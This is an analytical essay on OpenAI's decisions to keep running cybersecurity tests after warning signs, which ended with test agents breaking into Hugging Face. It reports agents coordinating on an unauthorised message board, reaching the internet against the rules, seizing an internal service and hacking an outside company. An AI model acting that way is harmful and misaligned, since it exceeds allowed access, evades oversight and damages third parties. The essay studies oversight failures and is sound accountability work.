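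Customers can stop trusting a company without finding anybody at fault, because they are only predicting what it will do. The disaster gives them a reason to trust B's management less than A's, but only until they learn that A decided the same way. They may still have good reason to avoid B's model and keep using A's, since only B's has proved to be flawed.

Taleb and Sandis count a damaged reputation as a form of exposure to loss, as when visible malpractice hurts a surgeon's reputation. They warn that this exposure gives little protection when the harm is hard to see or someone can shift the blame. A's release did no harm, so its customers will probably learn about the risk only if somebody publishes the file.

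## One decision judged by all three standards

In August 2026, OpenAI published much of its record of one of its own risky decisions. In July, AI models that it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI staff had found signs of trouble weeks earlier and let the tests continue. They had two clear chances to stop the tests, on 27 June and 7 July, and anyone judging them needs to reach a separate verdict on each.

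The tests measured how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran them in a closed environment, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to see what the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a smaller share came from the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol. The prototype ran as many separate agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves.

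### The file on each date

The dates in the table come from OpenAI's 26 August technical report and the accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave each other messages and reach the internet, in ways OpenAI had not allowed | An internal team saw some of this late in the month |
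| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to test agents that are exchanging messages and probing the network. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop | The responders and on-call staff |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service. Responders find that it has been under unauthorised administrator control, take it offline and fix the flaws they know about | The responders and the leaders in charge of them |
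| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume | OpenAI has not said who approved this |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the break-in. It tells Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | The whole company, then everyone |

The file for the first decision closes on 27 June, and the file for the second on 7 July. These cutoffs exclude some damaging material. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) described a separate episode that began in May, in which agents made more than 15,000 edits to a website for programmers. But Reuters' sources said OpenAI officials learned of it only weeks before the article appeared in September, so the episode can't show what anyone should have done in June.

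OpenAI's investigators also found that in May, agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts without permission. If the team that noticed the forbidden internet access also saw this, a break-in at Hugging Face was much easier to foresee. OpenAI has not said whether the team saw it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were getting online. A nonprofit's lawsuit makes a similar claim about what the company knew before the break-in, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. A court may treat what employees learn at work as known to their company, but anyone judging the leaders morally has to ask which people knew. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know the agents had a message board, but that statement doesn't cover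 the heads of research or the chief executive.

It is also largely OpenAI's own account. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check the main findings. METR and Redwood Research published an independent review, but it covered only events from 7 to 13 July, and so did not include the decision of 27 June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

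The harm was serious but limited. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

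### Whether continuing was a good bet

On both dates, OpenAI could have continued the tests, restricted them or stopped them. Restricting them might have meant running a few agents at a time, cut off from the service they had been misusing, while somebody monitored them. Stopping would have meant running no more tests until somebody understood why the agents were behaving this way.

OpenAI uses these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, so abandoning them for good could have made its products less safe. But delaying them for a few weeks would mostly have held up research on a prototype.

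The foreseeable harm on 27 June ranged from wasted computing time to an attack on an outside organisation. An attack was a real possibility because the agents' task was to exploit software, some of their safeguards were off, and a team had already seen forbidden internet access. Nobody had noticed any harm to outsiders since May, but that was little reassurance.

OpenAI has not published an estimate of the risk, so the following figures are only illustrative. Let one unit be the cost of delaying the tests by a day. Suppose that restricting them costs 5 units and prevents 60% of outside break-ins, that stopping them costs 20 units and prevents 90%, and that a break-in does 1,000 units of harm. If p is the chance of a break-in when the tests simply continue, the expected costs are

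continue: 1,000p

restrict: 5 + 400p

stop: 20 + 100p

| Chance of a break-in (p) | Continue | Restrict | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 7 | 20.5 |
| 2% | 20 | 13 | 22 |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 30 |

On these assumptions, continuing is unreasonable when p is above about 0.8%, and stopping is the best choice when p is above 5%. If one break-in in ten hit something like a hospital and did 50,000 units of harm, the average harm would be 5,900 units and the thresholds would fall to about 0.14% and 0.85%.

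By 27 June, responders had confirmed that agents built to find weaknesses were probing a network in ways nobody had intended. An estimate below 0.8% is hard to defend on that evidence, so OpenAI should at least have restricted the tests.

The evidence on 7 July was mixed. OpenAI had fixed the known flaws and tightened access, which lowered the risk, but it had also learned that agents could take over an internal service. A judge who now puts p at 10% should suspect hindsight bias. Halving the odds to make a rough correction for the effect Fischhoff measured gives about 5%. At that level, restricting and stopping are about equally good, and continuing has twice the expected loss of either.

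### What stopping would have prevented

The advice on 27 June concerned a single test run. Stopping only that run would probably have changed little, because agents in several later runs took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

A short pause of all the tests might not have helped either, since OpenAI tried one in July. It took the damaged service offline on 5 July, repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet in the first minutes of 8 July (UTC). If OpenAI had paused on 27 June and made the same repairs, the break-in might still have happened, but in a different week. To prevent it, OpenAI probably needed to keep the tests stopped until somebody had examined the agents' behaviour as well as the software.

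OpenAI believes its current monitoring, which checks the models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is some evidence that a longer stop to install better monitoring would have worked. But OpenAI has since used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitor, so the incident is not a fair test of what staff could have built in July. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, as the one on 27 June showed.

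The effect of the second decision is clearer. If the cybersecurity tests had not resumed on 7 July, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have been running, and this break-in would almost certainly not have happened. Some danger would have remained, because agents had also misbehaved during training.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for far more detail so that others could learn from it too. Under the counterfactual standard, lessons from the incident count in favour of continuing only to the extent that stopping would have lost them.

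Suppose the lessons were worth 300 units, and a careful investigation in late June would have yielded 200 of them. The break-in then added only 100 units of knowledge and caused 1,000 units of harm. The real proportions are unknown, but by late June OpenAI could already have discovered and published that its agents were cooperating without permission and reaching the internet. Axios notes that within weeks Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models. So the industry might have been warned without the attack on Hugging Face, unless OpenAI's disclosure prompted the others to look.

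Hugging Face never agreed to be harmed so that others could learn. There is also no sign that staff continued the tests to teach the industry about runaway agents, so they get no credit for those lessons under the reasoning standard.

### How far the warnings travelled

OpenAI concedes in its report that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A judge who knows how hindsight distorts memory should take this defence seriously. Nobody could have been expected to predict that the agents would choose Hugging Face, or how many would join in.

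But the defence works best for signals that were hard to tell from noise, and OpenAI's staff had already picked these out. The team in May saw internet access that the rules did not allow, and the responders on 27 June traced their alert to its source. It would still help to know how many similar alerts there were that month, because the on-call advice was an understandable habit if staff had traced dozens of them to agents that did no harm, but a bad mistake if this was the first.

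The more serious failure was that people did not pass on what they knew. The May team and the June responders had both seen the agents exchanging messages, yet the leaders handling the July outage apparently had not heard about it. They treated the outage as a software fault, fixed it and reported it to the software's maker. Their response was quick and competent for the problem they thought they had. But agents had just taken over one of the company's own services, which was reason enough to ask whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before.

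A small trial would also have helped. The leaders could have restarted a few agents and had someone read their reasoning for a day or two before letting the rest run. Instead, 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on their unauthorised board, by METR and Redwood's count, and OpenAI's monitoring did not stop them.

The on-call staff probably deserve less blame than the people who set up the tests. OpenAI is now writing rules about which behaviour staff must report and who can pause a test, which suggests that its earlier rules were unclear. A judge should not give this too much weight, because doing so would make a company that improves its rules after an accident look guiltier than one that does nothing. Even so, anyone who runs capable agents with their safeguards off should decide beforehand what would make them stop the run.

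### Two other endings

To check these verdicts against the opposite outcome, suppose the agents had got online on 8 July, found nothing useful and given up. No attorney general would have sent a subpoena. The advice of 27 June would still look poor, because staff had confirmed that agents were misbehaving and let them carry on. The decision of 7 July would look better than it does now, because many people would call it sound practice to find a fault, repair it, tell the manufacturer and go back to work. The break-in is therefore part of why it is tempting to call that decision reckless, and "careless" is a fairer word on the public evidence.

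Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent made its destructive requests to the company's cloud systems only as simulations. OpenAI's report gives no indication that anyone was relying on such restraint when they let the tests continue, so the limited damage is no defence of that choice. If the agents had wiped Hugging Face's data or disabled a hospital, the on-call staff would have been no more careless, but OpenAI would have owed the victims much more.

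### Matching responses to the findings

| Standard | Letting the run continue on 27 June | Resuming the tests on 7 July |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effects | A bad bet, unless the risk was below about 0.8% | Probably a bad bet, even after the repairs |
| Counterfactual | Made little difference if the alternative was to stop one run, but probably a large one if it was to stop all tests and investigate | Very probably made the difference |
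| Reasoning | Poor, because staff confirmed a warning and did not act on it | Mixed, because OpenAI made careful repairs but did not find out why the agents behaved as they did |

All three standards count against continuing without tighter controls. But the first decision was more poorly reasoned, while the second contributed more to the harm.

OpenAI owed Hugging Face an explanation, and it got in touch on the day it found the connection. Philip Torr, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that some companies might have been less forthcoming. However, Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long. Its handling of the German episode also weakens its claim to openness. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI kept the episode quiet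 and that some people there, including legal advisers, resisted a wider inquiry. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation and says the episode was unrelated to Hugging Face.

Within days of the disclosure, OpenAI stopped training and running the prototype. It also delayed other training and the release of its Astra model. Under its new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the alert of 27 June had counted as severe, this rule would have stopped the run. The rule addresses the right failure, but customers deciding whether to trust OpenAI need evidence that staff follow it.

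State attorneys general began to act in August. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states. Their letter told OpenAI to halt the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show it could control them, according to the Alabama Attorney General (2026), who issued a subpoena under consumer protection law on 24 August. The demand is consistent with the finding on expected effects, but some of the language in the two states' statements is inaccurate. Pennsylvania's says OpenAI released the model, which it never did. Alabama's accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight", but OpenAI's oversight detected the problem on 27 June. A fairer charge, and about as serious, is that staff let the run continue anyway.

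Other authorities followed:

- California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in late September, as announced in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In November the state sued OpenAI over its safety claims and the risks of its models, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).
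- Delaware served a subpoena of its own, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Investigators could ask whether OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a release, had any power over internal tests.
- The Federal Trade Commission was reportedly looking into OpenAI and other developers by the end of September, as noted by Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.
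- The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, and the investigations it is considering may not open until January, according to Stanciuc. It is also examining the German episode, on which OpenAI has filed a report (The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) has the details).

A European fine for the July break-in would be difficult because the break-in happened before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, and lawyers dispute whether the law's research exemption covers tests like these. The nonprofit's lawsuit is less about punishment and asks a California court to prevent a repeat, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

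With subpoenas, investigators could find out what the public file doesn't show, such as who approved the restart on 7 July, what the on-call staff knew about the events of May, whether anybody objected, and whether a deadline influenced either decision. They could also find out what Hugging Face lost and whether OpenAI has paid for it. The answers could change the verdicts on particular people. If someone asked to stop the tests and a manager refused because of a launch date, that manager was reckless. If someone senior told the on-call staff before 27 June that such behaviour was normal, that person deserves most of the blame for what happened that day.
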